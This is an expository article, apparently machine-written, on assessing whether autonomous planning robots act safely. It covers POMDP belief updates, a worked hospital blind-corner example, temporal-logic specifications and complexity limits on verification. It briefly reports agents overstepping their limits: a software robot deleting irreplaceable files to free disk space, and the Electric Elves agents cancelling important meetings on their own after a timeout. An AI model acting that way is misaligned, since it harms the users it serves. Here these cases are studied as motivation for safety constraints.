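# Judging whether a planning robot's actions are safe: the limits of proof and the use of explanation

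## Asking whether a planning robot is safe

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Many such robots choose by planning. A program predicts the outcome of each available action and selects the action with the best predicted outcome. Engineers have built autonomous robots to inspect mines, follow undersea pipes and hand parts to factory workers, and hospitals use robots as porters. Quirke (2026), in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, reported that the lift manufacturer Schindler had adapted a Swiss hospital so that robots could more easily move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste around it.

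A robot in a corridor cannot fully predict the results of its actions, because a wheel may slip, a sensor may miss a trolley, or a visitor may step out of a doorway. Someone, such as an engineer, a hospital's safety officer or a regulator, still has to decide whether its actions are safe enough. Mathematical proof can establish what the robot will do in a formal description of its surroundings, but a complete proof is usually out of reach. Tests show how the robot behaved in the cases people tried. Because the planner compares predicted consequences, it may also be possible to extract the reasons for a choice from it, but it is an open question how far such reasons can make up for missing proof. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of 30 specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) described the whole issue of assuring autonomous systems as unresolved.

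### How a planning agent works

A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a model of the world. The model describes the possible situations, the available actions and the results of those actions. A state is everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, the state might include the robot's position and speed and whether somebody is standing ahead. If it leaves out a wet floor, the planner cannot allow for it. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, pointed out that an expert must write the model, or a program must learn it from data, before planning can start.

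*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that moves between hallway intersections in an office building. When the robot tries to move, it sometimes stays where it is and sometimes goes too far. A fixed list of actions works badly here, because after one overshoot the robot would carry out every later action in the wrong place. The planner therefore computes a policy, which is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation.

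The standard mathematical form of this problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores each action in each state. Results are uncertain, but the agent always knows which state it is in now. The planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to:

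Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here the sum runs over all possible next states, V(s′) is the value of acting optimally from s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In every state, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q.

That formula doesn't forbid harmful states, and a collision only lowers the average reward. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a six-by-six grid that gains 1,000 points for reaching a flag, loses 1 for each step and loses 5 for hitting an obstacle. Each move has a one in five chance of overshooting by a square. In one run planned by a widely used algorithm, the robot overshot twice, hit an obstacle the second time and went on to collect its reward. A collision reduces the reward by only as much as five extra steps, so the penalty does little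 to steer the planner around obstacles. Designers can raise the penalty, but if they want a limit on harm, they have to state it separately.

### When the robot cannot tell which state it is in

Another problem for the office robot is that a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only imperfect signs of the state. It adds a set of observations to the model and, for each state, the probability of each observation. The agent doesn't know its state, so it keeps a belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state it might be in. The policy now maps beliefs to actions.

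After each action a and observation o, the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a one-third probability of being on each identical square. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise go the opposite way. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 10%, 45% and 45% for squares one, two and four. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on square four, at the eastern end, rises to 73.6%.

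All three squares keep a probability above zero in that example. The set of states with a probability above zero is called the belief support. It matters for safety because a requirement that something bad be impossible depends only on which states are in the support, so a state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one with a probability of one half.

Planning with beliefs also gives a robot a reason to gather information before it acts. Lauri and colleagues used a textbook puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, with a treasure worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. Listening reduces the agent's reward by 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at once is worth −45 on average. After one listen it is worth −6.5, and after two listens that agree it is worth about +6.7, so the agent should listen at least twice. Similarly,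 a vehicle that slows down at a junction without signals may lose a few seconds but learn what the pedestrians intend.

Some planners compute the whole policy before the robot sets off. Exact methods of this kind suit small problems, up to a few dozen states. For very large problems, engineers use online planning. The planner works out an action for the current belief only, the robot acts and takes a new reading, and the planner starts again.

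### The robot at the blind corner

One small example will recur from here on. All its numbers are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A hospital delivery robot reaches a blind corner. A person is around the corner 2% of the time. When someone is there, the robot's sensor misses them 10% of the time, and when nobody is there, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the robot goes round at full speed when someone is there, it hits them 5% of the time. In the model, it never hits anyone if it creeps round, but the crossing takes four seconds longer. The hospital's rule allows full speed if the risk of a collision is at most 0.02% per crossing, and the planner takes the faster option whenever the rule allows it.

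The sensor can give a clear reading in two ways. Either a person is there and the sensor misses them, with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or nobody is there and the sensor is right, with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. After a clear reading, the chance that a person is there is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.931), or 0.21%. Multiplying this by the 5% chance of a hit gives a collision risk of 0.0107%. This is under the limit, so the robot goes at full speed.

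| What the sensor shows | How often | Chance of a person | Collision risk at full speed | Robot's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 93.3% | 0.21% | 0.0107% | full speed |
| Alarm | 6.7% | 26.9% | 1.34% | creep |
| No sensor fitted | – | 2% | 0.1% | creep |

With the sensor, the robot has to creep at about one crossing in fifteen instead of every one. Nearly three quarters of the alarms that make it creep are false.

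*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) models a fuller version of this problem, in which a car approaches an obstruction that may hide a pedestrian. The model is a POMDP with a yes-or-no variable for whether the pedestrian exists. A naive update would lower the probability of a pedestrian each time the car saw nobody, even while the hidden spot stayed out of view. The paper's method keeps the probability from falling until the car can see where the pedestrian would be. In simulation, the car slowed in advance and collided significantly less often than cars using reactive, rule-based or learned controllers.

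The trade-off between speed and caution is also less fixed than in the invented four-second example. In *Speed Maps* (2021), a robot in a corridor slowed before a turn with a bystander hidden just round the corner, saw the person earlier and gave them more room. It reached its goal in 28 seconds, compared with 29.1 for a robot with a constant speed limit, because it could go faster on the open stretches. *Regulated Pure Pursuit for Robot Path Tracking* (2023) reports a similar test with a physical robot, in which an obstacle appeared behind a 90-degree turn after the robot had committed to it. The test was run ten times for each of three path-following algorithms. All three used the same collision check, which was enough to prevent collisions at the speeds of service robots, and slowing in the turn gave the robot more time to react.

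### Four questions in one

"Is it safe?" can mean at least four things at that corner, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Asking whether a planning robot is safe can mean asking whether its current action is safe. After a clear reading, full speed carries a risk of 0.0107%, below the limit of 0.02%, so it is safe under the hospital's rule. In two of every thousand crossings, somebody is behind the corner although the sensor reads clear. A collision on one of those crossings would not show that the robot had broken the rule, because the rule allows a small risk.

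A person might instead want to know whether the plan is safe to its end. On a route with ten such corners, each with a clear reading and with independent risks, the chance of a collision is about 0.11%, more than five times what the rule allows for a single crossing. Safety also depends on the distance the robot needs to stop, which Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, illustrated with a robot on a straight line. A robot at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At one metre per second, with braking of one metre per second squared, that is half a metre. A robot moving towards a wall at that speed and already closer than half a metre has not yet collided but is certain to. If the obstacle is itself approaching at one metre per second, the robot has to stop and then back away equally fast, and the distance grows to two metres. Fraichard used the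 term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every possible future of the robot ends in a crash. A planner that checks only a short way ahead can steer the robot into such a state without predicting a collision.

The policy has to be safe in every situation the robot may meet. The corner has two possible readings, so anyone can check the policy by hand, and both rows comply. Over all crossings, the robot hits somebody with probability 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05, or once in ten thousand. A robot that passed such corners 200 times a day would hit someone about every fifty days without ever breaking its rule. Whether a hospital should accept that depends on what counts as harm, which is hard to define. A realistic policy has to cover every belief the robot could reach, and an online planner never writes its policy out, so an inspector has no complete policy to read.

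All of these answers depend on the model, but the hospital's patients will care whether the robot is safe in the real world. Suppose that during visiting hours a person is behind the corner 5% of the time, not 2%. The true risk after a clear reading is then 0.0275%, which is over the limit, but the planner still uses 2% and sends the robot round the corner at full speed. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments*, a 2025 paper, identifies this weakness in POMDP planning, noting that reliable probabilities are difficult to obtain in cluttered places with many hidden areas.

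The claim that a creeping robot never hits anyone is just as fragile. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) includes a test with a "never-stopping human", someone who keeps walking down a narrow corridor, as a person looking at a phone might. The robot slowed, tried to back away, gave up and was hit.

A good service record does not prove that a robot is safe either. Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, all of which had run in crowds without noticeable collisions, and found that every method violated at least one basic condition for safe motion. Fraichard conjectured that the people had avoided the robots. If so, the same robots might be less safe in a hospital, where some patients cannot step aside.

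### Proof, tests and explanations

Proving something about a robot requires a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do, written so that a program can check it. A safety property is a specification that some bad state never occurs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) adds that if a run of the system violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A delivery robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the safety property of never hitting anyone, but fails the liveness property of eventually making its delivery. For planning under uncertainty, it is often more useful to have a looser kind of safety property that allows the bad state to occur with no more than a stated probability, such as the 0.02% limit.

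Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification. A common technique is model checking, which *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) described as checking a logical property against all possible executions of a model. The sums at the corner are a small verification, since they cover every reading and every state in the model. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey of research from 2007 to 2024, justifies verification on a larger scale on the grounds that robots increasingly work in nuclear, aerospace, transport and other settings where failure is serious.

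Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and checking what happens. It can reveal problems that the model omits. In one of the projects that Farrell and colleagues reviewed, a robotic arm for capturing space debris appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but trials on the physical hardware exposed gaps. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argued that no model of the real world can be precise, so they assigned proof to the high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation to the control of movement, and tests in real environments to the hardware. The basic tools of established safety engineering also include hazard analysis, redundancy and monitoring during operation, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

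An explanation gives the planner's reasons for its choice in a form that a person can use. Fisher and colleagues held that it is often vital to know why autonomous software chose an action, as well as what it did and when. They favoured agents that have explicit reasons for their choices and can give them on request. If a nurse asks why the delivery robot did not slow down, the planner in the example can answer that the sensor read clear, the risk was 0.0107% against a limit of 0.02%, and creeping would have added four seconds.

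## Stating what counts as harm

The rule at the blind corner covers one harm, a collision, and sets one limit, 0.02% per crossing. Somebody had to choose both before an engineer could prove that the robot obeys the rule. Such a proof would not show whether the robot blocks fire exits or brings a drug an hour late.

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to define harm in a form that a planner can use. The title refers to the First Law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni imagined two machines that do damage while following orders. A construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steam roller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software robot told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting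 irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Both plans reach their goal, so a planner that checks only the goal will accept them.

### Safety and tidiness as constraints

Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints. The stricter one, dont-disturb, protects conditions that the agent must never break. Suppose a plan consists of actions A₁ to Aₙ. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after action Aⱼ. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables in C:

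if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The sign ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. If the condition held for some object at the start, it must still hold for that object after every action.

The agent is therefore responsible only for damage it adds. If C is the condition that a user's files are protected against reading, the agent must not make a protected file readable, but it does not have to protect a file that was already readable. Dont-disturb constraints also never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

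The weaker constraint, restore, makes the agent clean up after itself. A plan satisfies restore(C) with respect to a goal G if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final description Wₙ matters here. An agent may uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again before it finishes. The last part of the formula lifts the constraint when the goal requires the change.

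Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and the goal above restore. An agent should refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to free it is to delete valuable documents. It should carry out an order even if doing so requires leaving a file uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals, abandoning any that it cannot achieve. If two actions would both reach the goal but only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose that one, because it ignores tidiness when choosing between them. Weld and Etzioni accepted this flaw because most messes in kitchens and computer systems are easy to reverse.

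### Testing a plan for harm

A planner of this type builds a plan one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The comparison has three possible results: the effect certainly breaks the constraint, cannot break it, or breaks it under some condition, which the comparison returns as a logical expression.

The constraint in the disk example is dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)). It requires every document f either to be on a backup tape or to remain on the disk as a file. To free space, the planner considers deleting a document named paper.tex. The deletion has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), so the constraint then holds only if the document is on tape. The test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), the condition under which the deletion does harm. The planner then has four possible repairs.

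| Repair | What the planner does | Result for paper.tex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file exists at the start |
| Confront | Prevents the condition that triggers the harmful effect | Fails, because deletion removes the file under all conditions |
| Evade | Makes the rest of the constraint true, so that the effect does no harm | Works: copy the file to tape |
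| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | Works if there is another way to free space |

Confronting works when wiping a kitchen counter would drop crumbs on a clean floor, because the robot can catch the crumbs as they fall.

Each test is quick, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects of the action and c is the number of basic conditions in the constraint. Refusing actions can speed up planning by leaving fewer options, but it can also make the planner search much longer for a safe plan, or search forever.

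Weld and Etzioni's agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints. They considered having the agent prove each action harmless before taking it, which they called elegant but computationally intractable. They also decided against scoring every outcome with a utility function, because the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

The low computational overhead depends on strong assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a fixed, predictable effect. The hospital corner violates all three. The robot does not know whether anybody is there, people move about on their own, and driving round at full speed when someone is there causes a collision 5% of the time. Weld and Etzioni knew that these assumptions were a serious limit, and ended by asking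 how to remove the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Constraints for an agent that is unsure

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe took up the question in 2001, and *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gave a fuller account. The researchers worked on Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group in California a software agent named Friday. The agent could postpone its user's meetings, order lunch or volunteer the user to give a talk. It could also hand a decision to the user, who might not answer.

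The first version of Friday learned its rules from examples of what users preferred. If the rules called for asking the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday then cancelled a meeting with the division director, another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out, and a third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give.

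The designers replaced these rules with an MDP. Its actions include handing over the decision, waiting and postponing the meeting, and its reward function penalizes keeping people waiting. Users could add their own constraints by forbidding or requiring particular states. Under its policy, the agent must have zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state and must reach a required state with probability one. Users could forbid or require particular actions in the same way. Some forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade them to act alone when the user was in the office at the time of the meeting, because the user would always answer then.

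The planner works backwards from these constraints. It forbids any action that could lead to a forbidden state. If a state then has no permitted actions, the planner forbids that state too, along with any action that could lead to it. For each state, the planner stores whether a violation is possible, which requirements the agent is sure to meet, and the expected reward. It compares actions on these three items in that order, so no expected reward, however large, can outweigh a possible violation. Scerri and colleagues proved that the finished policy breaks a forbidding constraint with probability zero exactly when the stored value for the starting state shows that no violation is possible.

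A prohibition may conflict with a requirement. By default the planner obeys the prohibition, although designers can reverse this priority. The planner can then use the stored values to tell the user that a requirement will go unmet. This improves on an agent that simply refuses, because the user learns that the instructions may be incompatible.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four serious mistakes happened again, but this is weak evidence for the constraints because Scerri and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to the penalties in the reward function. For example, the high penalty for a mistaken cancellation made Friday ask its user before cancelling. The main evidence for the constraints is the proof, which holds only if the model contains every transition that can really happen.

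Tambe and others later extended the work to mixed teams of people and agents. In *Asimovian Multiagents* (2006), Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues observed that Asimov's laws leave "harm" very abstract, and that designers must define it concretely for each system. They also argued that an agent with imperfect information must detect and overcome its own uncertainty before it can be sure of obeying the laws.

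### Writing a safety requirement today

The simplest specification is a set of forbidden states. For the robot at the corner, this set contains every state in which it is touching a person. This works well for harms that an inspector could recognise in a snapshot. It is awkward for rules about order, such as "sound the horn before turning", unless the designer adds a record of past events to the state.

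Temporal logic can express such rules directly. It combines ordinary logical conditions with operators for time: **G** for always, **F** for eventually, **X** for at the next step and **U** for until. If b means the robot is touching somebody, then **G** ¬b means it never does. Quartey (2026) pointed out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that no finite run can prove that a formula like this holds forever, because a violation may still come later. For a single delivery, a better formula is (¬b) **U** (g ∧ ¬b), where g means the robot has arrived. It requires the robot to reach its destination and to touch nobody up to and including that moment, so a program can determine by the end of the trip whether the robot met it.

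A program can translate many such formulas into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur to track which parts of the requirement the robot has met. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a system that checks recorded simulations this way and reports when a violation began and how long it lasted. The system reads exact positions from the simulator, but a physical robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

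Signal temporal logic applies to measured quantities such as distance and speed, and gives each run a score called the satisfaction margin. Wan and colleagues use the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. The margin is positive if it closes at 0.1 metres and negative if it closes at 0.3. Closing at 0.05 metres scores higher than closing at 0.2 because it leaves more room for error. If the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from people, a run with a closest approach of 0.6 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres, and a run with a closest approach of 0.45 metres has a margin of −0.05 metres.

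An engineer can use the margin to find near misses that a yes-or-no check would record as successes. However, the margin measures distance, not probability, so a robot that speeds round the corner may get an excellent margin if the corridor happens to be empty.

### Never, or no more than a stated probability

All of these forms can set either an absolute or a probabilistic limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) explains that every state is either safe or unsafe when nothing is random, but randomness makes safety a matter of degree. In some states, even the safest available action carries a large risk.

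An absolute limit cannot express that comparison. Suppose the hospital forbids collisions, using the method of Scerri and colleagues. After a clear reading, full speed has a 0.0107% chance of causing a collision, so the planner forbids it. Creeping round never causes a collision in the model, so the robot creeps. Now suppose the engineers decide, more realistically, that creeping has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and that standing still does too, because someone may walk into the robot. Every action can then lead to a forbidden state, so the constraint no longer favours the safer actions, and the planner compares all the actions on requirements and then reward. If they also tie on requirements, it chooses full speed, because that is fastest. It can still warn a person that a violation is possible.

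More evidence does not help the robot satisfy an absolute limit. Suppose it stops at the corner and takes several readings, each with the same error rates as before and with errors that are independent of one another. After n clear readings, the probability that somebody is there is:

0.02 × 0.10ⁿ / (0.02 × 0.10ⁿ + 0.98 × 0.95ⁿ)

This falls quickly, but it is above zero for every n. The person never leaves the belief support, so the robot can never be allowed full speed if the risk must be zero. An engineer could permit full speed by setting the sensor's miss rate to zero in the model, but the real sensor would still miss people.

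A probabilistic limit allows the robot to use the evidence, but the limit is incomplete until it includes a period. At 0.0107% per crossing, 200 such crossings a day give a 2.1% chance of at least one collision that day:

1 − (1 − 0.000107)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.021

Over thirty days and 6,000 crossings, the same calculation gives about a 47% chance of a collision, even though the robot obeys its rule at every crossing. If the robot took the full 0.02% risk the rule allows at each crossing, the chance would be 70%. The hospital may have chosen 0.02% because it sounds small, without multiplying it by the number of crossings.

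Suppose the hospital instead accepts at most a 1% chance of a collision in thirty days. With 200 crossings a day, each crossing can then carry a risk of about 0.00017%. The robot now needs three clear readings instead of one to cross at full speed.

| Clear readings in a row | Chance of a person | Collision risk at full speed | Chance of a collision in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.0107% | 47% |
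| 2 | 0.023% | 0.0011% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.0024% | 0.00012% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.000026% | 0.0000013% | 0.008% |

The stricter limit makes the robot spend some time on extra readings, whereas a limit of zero would make it creep at every crossing. The figures assume that the errors are independent, but a sensor that misses someone because a trolley is in the way will probably miss them again on the next reading.

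A specification should also fix the situations in which the limit applies. The robot's average risk over all crossings is 0.01%, because it creeps after every alarm. If the hospital set its limit of 0.02% on that average, the robot could drive at full speed after one alarm in nine and still meet the limit. Each time it did so, it would have a 1.34% chance of hitting someone, which is 67 times the limit, even though the sensor had given a warning. Learning algorithms from Krzysztof Czarnecki and co-authors avoid this averaging by applying the limit on reaching forbidden states in every state. For the delivery robot, a sensible specification would have one limit for each crossing, given what the sensor shows, and another for the month.

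The choice between "never" and "at most p" therefore depends on whether, in the model, the robot has an action that rules out the harm. A hospital can reasonably forbid its robot ever to enter an operating theatre, since the robot can always stay outside. If the robot has to work among people, though, the hospital can't rule out all contact with them and can only require that the probability of contact be at most p.

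### How a specification goes wrong

A specification may leave out a harm. The software robot that deleted documents met its precise goal, but nobody had written down that the documents mattered. When a harm is left out, the checker has no condition to test, so it passes the plan, and people find out when they look at the result. Checking only the final state makes omissions more likely because, as Wan and colleagues note, a run can satisfy such a check exactly and still fail the task. A delivery robot tested only on whether the box reached the ward would pass even if it knocked over a drip stand on the way.

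If a definition of harm leaves out using up resources, the gap is hard to fix. Weld and Etzioni suggested labelling valuable resources so that the agent would use as little of them as possible, but they warned that finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan that reaches the goal.

An agent can remedy some omissions by asking the user. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied an agent that does not know which of its side effects the user would mind. If it cannot find a policy whose side effects are all known to be safe, it asks about as few of the others as it can, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The designer therefore does not have to list every preference in advance. However, the agent can ask only about side effects that its model represents, so a robot whose model omits drip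 stands will never ask about them.

Harm by inaction is easy to miss because most safety constraints are prohibitions, and a robot that never leaves its charger violates none of them. Yet a drug may arrive late, or a nurse may have to fetch it. The first Fridays caused this kind of harm when they left people waiting in a meeting room. Specifying states that the agent must reach partly addresses the problem. Scerri and colleagues treated such a requirement as unmet if the agent might loop with no fixed limit on the number of steps, even if it would almost certainly reach the state in the end. A plain **F** ("eventually") in temporal logic is weaker, because a delivery next week also satisfies it. A hospital that needs a drug within ten minutes has to include that limit in the specification.

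Asimov's law also requires the robot to prevent harm that it did not cause. Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it stops people from harming themselves, and sketched a version of their constraints that names whose actions the agent must watch. They warned that such an agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working. They expected users to find it extremely annoying. They also worried that it might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. For a delivery robot, a modest duty, such as reporting a person on the floor, is much easier to specify than a general duty to prevent harm.

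A specification can also cover the right subject but misstate the instruction. Quartey gives the formula **F**(k ∧ **F** f), where k is true while the robot is in the kitchen and f is true while it is beside the fridge. The formula allows the robot to visit the fridge first, as long as it visits the fridge again after reaching the kitchen, so it is looser than the instruction it resembles, "go to the kitchen, then to the fridge". If the two places overlap, one stop can satisfy both parts. If k stands for a disinfection station and f for a patient's room, the formula permits the robot to enter the room before visiting the station, and a planner could prove that such a plan satisfies the formula.

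A mistake like this produces a false success, so running the same checker again will not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to compare the formula, or the behaviour it permits, with what the user meant. The risk grows when a language model writes the specification. Wan and colleagues describe two systems in which a model writes constraints for a robot. One tests that the generated code runs, but neither checks that the constraint matches the task.

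Quartey's own system, LIMP, also uses a language model to turn conversational instructions into temporal logic, but it lets the user inspect the translation. It builds an automaton from the formula, describes the automaton's steps in English and accepts corrections before the robot plans. A nurse who read that the robot might enter the patient's room before disinfection could object without knowing any logic. The nurse would have to notice the problem, though, and an English description of a long formula may be hard to check. Showing the nurse a few example runs that the formula permits, including one in which the robot enters the patient's room before disinfection, would make the error easier to see.

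## Why a full proof is usually out of reach

A hospital can state exactly what its robot must do and still be unable to prove that the robot will do it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A laptop can answer some questions about planning robots in under a second. Others would take any computer longer than anyone could wait, and for some, no program can give the right answer in every case. Checking an existing policy is often much easier than determining whether any safe policy exists, so a theorem about finding policies may not apply to checking them.

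### A case that works

Proof works well when the policy is fixed, its memory is small, and the model is finite and complete. The delivery robot under the stricter monthly limit is an example. It stops at the corner and takes up to three readings. It creeps as soon as it gets an alarm, and goes round at full speed only after three clear readings. The robot has to store only the number of clear readings so far, or the fact that there was an alarm, so its policy needs five memory states. The model has two states, one with someone behind the corner and one with nobody there. For simplicity, people in the model stand still while the robot takes its readings.

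Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, describe how to combine a policy with a model. The checker pairs every state of the model with every memory state of the policy, which gives ten pairs here. The policy has already settled every choice of action, so each pair leads to other pairs with known probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. If the policy takes action a in memory state m, then

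P(s′, m′ | s, m) = T(s, a, s′) Σ P(o | s′)

where the sum runs over the observations o that change the robot's memory from m to m′. The checker then writes x(s, m) for the chance of a collision starting from each pair, with one equation per pair:

x(s, m) = Σ P(s′, m′ | s, m) x(s′, m′)

A collision has x = 1 and a safe crossing has x = 0. If someone is behind the corner, x is 0.05 after three clear readings, because full speed then hits them 5% of the time. After two clear readings, x is 0.10 × 0.05, because the sensor has to miss the person once more, and before any reading it is 0.10³ × 0.05. Someone is there 2% of the time, so this calculation is a complete proof, for this policy and this model, that the overall risk is one in a million per crossing. The risk for the policy that takes a single reading is one in ten thousand.

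The person hidden from the robot round the corner does not make the check harder, because the checker has the whole model and works through both cases. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk used the same pairing in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* to prove that checking is easy when the model lists its states one by one. The task is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Many processors working in parallel can do it faster still.

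### How facts multiply into states

Engineers usually describe the world with facts that can be true or false, and state how each action changes each fact, rather than listing states one by one. Littman and colleagues use the example of building a sand castle, where the two facts are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging twice produces a moat with probability 0.75, so a plan to dig twice and then build succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 44%.

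Two yes-or-no facts give four possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. If the hospital's model records whether somebody is standing behind each of twenty corners, its twenty short entries describe 1,048,576 possible states. A computer can still work through a million states. With forty corners there are about 1.1 trillion, and the checker has to pair each one with every memory state of the policy.

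Littman and colleagues proved that checking a policy that may repeat its steps is PSPACE-complete when the model consists of facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. The known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so adding a single fact can double the work. The only difference from the easy case is that the description of the model is shorter, since the policy and the question are the same.

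A policy with a short description can also have an enormous memory. A program with twenty yes-or-no memory cells has over a million possible memory states. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of a small policy in a POMDP, over a finite run, is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take very long.

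These theorems apply to the hardest models of a given size, and a real model may be easier to check. If what people do at each corner is independent of what people do at the others, an engineer can check twenty models with two states each instead of one with about a million. This doesn't work if someone who leaves one corner may turn up at the next.

Model checking is the usual method in robotics, despite the growing number of states. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* surveyed 181 papers and found that 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, in which a person or a program derives a property from general rules without listing states. The use of theorem proving has grown in recent years, and the survey suggests that the explosion in the number of states may be the reason.

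### Finding a safe policy when the state is hidden

If a policy fails its check, the engineer needs to know whether any safe policy exists before deciding whether to look for a better one or tell the hospital that its rule is impossible to meet. The answer is much harder to compute when the robot cannot observe the state, as the table shows for models that list their states.

| Question | State visible (MDP) | State hidden (POMDP) |
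| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this policy, with a listed memory, obey the limit? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| What is the best policy over a limited number of steps? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can any policy avoid harm for ever with probability one? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can any policy keep the risk of harm within a stated limit for ever? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

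*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved the result for a limited number of steps. In an MDP the policy needs only the current state, and a planner can work backwards from the last step. In a POMDP the best action may depend on everything the robot has observed. With two possible readings per step, there are over a billion possible histories after thirty steps. At the blind corner only the number of clear readings in the history matters, but a planner cannot rely on such a simplification in general.

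The result about a stated limit is more severe. Chatterjee and colleagues list the problem as undecidable for safety properties, which means that no program can give the correct answer for every input. A program could try policies with one memory state, then two, then three, and stop when it found one that obeyed the limit. Until it found one, it could not rule out that a policy with more memory would work. Chatterjee and colleagues add that problems about a stated probability remain undecidable when the policy must have a finite memory, as any policy on a real robot must.

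Accepting a rough answer does not generally help. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a result about an agent that receives no observations and has to choose a sequence of actions in advance. Even if we know that either some sequence succeeds at least 99% of the time or every sequence succeeds at most 1% of the time, no program can always tell which is true.

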